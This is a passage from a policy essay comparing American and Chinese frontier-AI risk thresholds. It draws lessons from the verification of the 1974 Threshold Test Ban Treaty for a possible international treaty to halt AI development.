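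Both sides therefore name chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, uncontrolled AI research and loss of control. They differ more on persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports the Shanghai laboratory's tests of frontier models, placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework three months before the tests. Google DeepMind is closer to the Chinese view. It added a manipulation level in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025).

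The levels don't match, as the wording for biological weapons shows.

| Text | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice with known threats | Safeguards before release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, red line of 2025 | "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" | Possible limits on development or release |
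| Tse and colleagues, red zone | The red lines of the Shanghai framework's second version, with a wider safety margin | Release suspended |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Risk graded by use, scale and level of intelligence | Measures to match the grade |

The Shanghai wording mentions neither a novice nor a baseline. Read literally, it would cover the earlier example of a model that saved a trained virologist eighteen months, though OpenAI would put that model in its lowest tier. Yet the laboratory found no model over any red line in July 2025, the same month OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biology. The two organisations used different tests and rules of evidence, so it is impossible to say whose level is stricter in practice.

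States may find it easier to agree on levels of harm. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They point out that this definition fits both the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and California's SB 53, which did not need to be coordinated to arrive at similar levels.

Chinese officials and researchers also disagree among themselves. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An official white paper on arms control mentioned the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but not AI's other weapons risks or cyberattacks. Opinion may have shifted since then. In August 2026, *AI Safety in China* announced that several models had crossed a key threshold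 on Concordia AI's monitoring platform.

On this evidence, the objection holds for the levels but not for the categories. Scientists from both countries already work on the subject together. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, even recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to have company-style safety policies. They think these policies would fit the prevention and monitoring stages of China's existing emergency system, which the government has used for natural disasters and epidemics. A Chinese government could therefore adopt the method without accepting any American threshold.

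TC260's list of security risks also includes export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software, an item no American company would include. Governments bring their own interests to a list of dangers, just as companies do.

### A nuclear limit that was hard to measure

States that agree on a threshold still have to determine whether their rivals are keeping to it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they would respect the limit from 1976, but they did not ratify the treaty until 1990. In the meantime, each had to estimate the size of the other's tests using distant seismometers.

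Seismologists converted the magnitude of the shock into a yield with a formula of this kind:

Magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The values of a and b depend on the rock. Commonly used figures are 3.92 and 0.81 for the American site in Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where older, colder rock carries the waves better. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that reading into the Nevada formula would get more than 450 kilotons, three times the limit.

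American analysts knew they had to correct the readings for the rock but disagreed about how much. Tests near the limit appeared to exceed it if the correction was too small. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations. Four years later, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the readings were consistent with Soviet compliance.

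Even with the right formula, random error could have made legal tests appear to break the limit. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. If 95 percent of errors fall within that range and errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a test of 120 kilotons would appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit about 26 percent of the time. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, this would happen about 5 percent of the time.

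The two governments reduced the error by allowing each other to take measurements at their test sites. In 1988 each measured a nuclear test at the other's site, using a cable in a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed shows the yield. A new protocol, signed in June 1990, gave each side the right to make such measurements for any test planned above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site and take rock samples for any test planned above 35. It also provided for seismic stations on the other side's territory. The treaty took effect that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test.

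The protocol is more useful to AI negotiators than the 150-kiloton limit. Inspection rights began at about a quarter of the permitted yield, so inspectors would already be present when a test came near the limit. The parties had also agreed early on that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody could hit 150 kilotons exactly. A halt treaty could likewise allow inspections of a developer well below the trigger and specify what happens after a borderline result.

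The comparison with nuclear testing has limits. An explosion's yield is a physical quantity that can be expressed in kilotons, but there is no agreed unit for a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon. A large nuclear test also shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run produces no such signal. And a model that exceeds a threshold can be copied, so even a slight breach may have lasting effects.

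In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su and Jia (2025), both at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warn more generally against reasoning from nuclear weapons to AI. They think people who stress how disruptive both technologies are tend to overlook how differently the two work and affect the world. They also think a Cold War framework oversimplifies the rivalry between the United States and China and ignores everyone else. The second warning matters here because the test ban needed only two governments to agree, whereas a halt would also depend on countries that host data centres, make chips or have developers of their own.

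### Keeping the categories and setting the rest

States could keep the companies' threshold categories but decide the level, the tests and the response themselves. Several writers cited above favour parts of this approach. Pistillo wants standards bodies to define the capabilities, Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set the thresholds, and Karnofsky expected regulators to be stricter than the companies.

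It would be enough to begin with the categories that companies and Chinese texts share: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research automation and loss of control. Governments could require reports on manipulation and other dangers without making them grounds for a halt.

To set a threshold, the parties would first agree on the harm and then work back to the capability that could cause it. OpenAI did not do this when it lowered its harm figure for California. The parties would also state who receives the model's help, how much help they receive, and the date of the baseline used for comparison, and they would set a stricter threshold for models with open weights. They could check their draft against a British government standard, cited by Pistillo, that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. As currently worded, none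 of the companies' weapons thresholds would meet that standard.

Companies would still do much of the testing, because no government has enough people to replace them. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies explained in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China's official framework already combines self-assessment by companies, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. The framework is guidance rather than law, although a legal scholar told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could use it as a yardstick. A treaty would also need a way for other governments to check the regulators, and a common test that worked like the banks' output floor.

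The response depends on whether danger or safety has to be proven. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views. Luca Righetti wants tests so convincing that a bad result would persuade policymakers to pause development. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed treaties of their own, think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. States could apply each rule at a different level. Above a lower inspection level, a developer would have to show that its own model was safe before continuing. Only strong evidence that a model had crossed a higher level would halt all developers. This would spare most developers from false alarms, but work on a dangerous model could still continue if its developer wrongly judged it safe and there was no strong evidence that it had crossed the higher level.

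Governments would also have conflicts of interest. Each would want a threshold just above what its own companies or armed forces were building, and would know less than those companies about what level that was. The United States and the Soviet Union chose a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests that still allowed them to develop weapons, and critics complained at the time that it was too high to restrain either side. States that set their own AI thresholds could do the same. To make this harder, they could agree on the harm and how to test for it before anyone tested current models, so that no government would know which of its own developers would trigger a halt.
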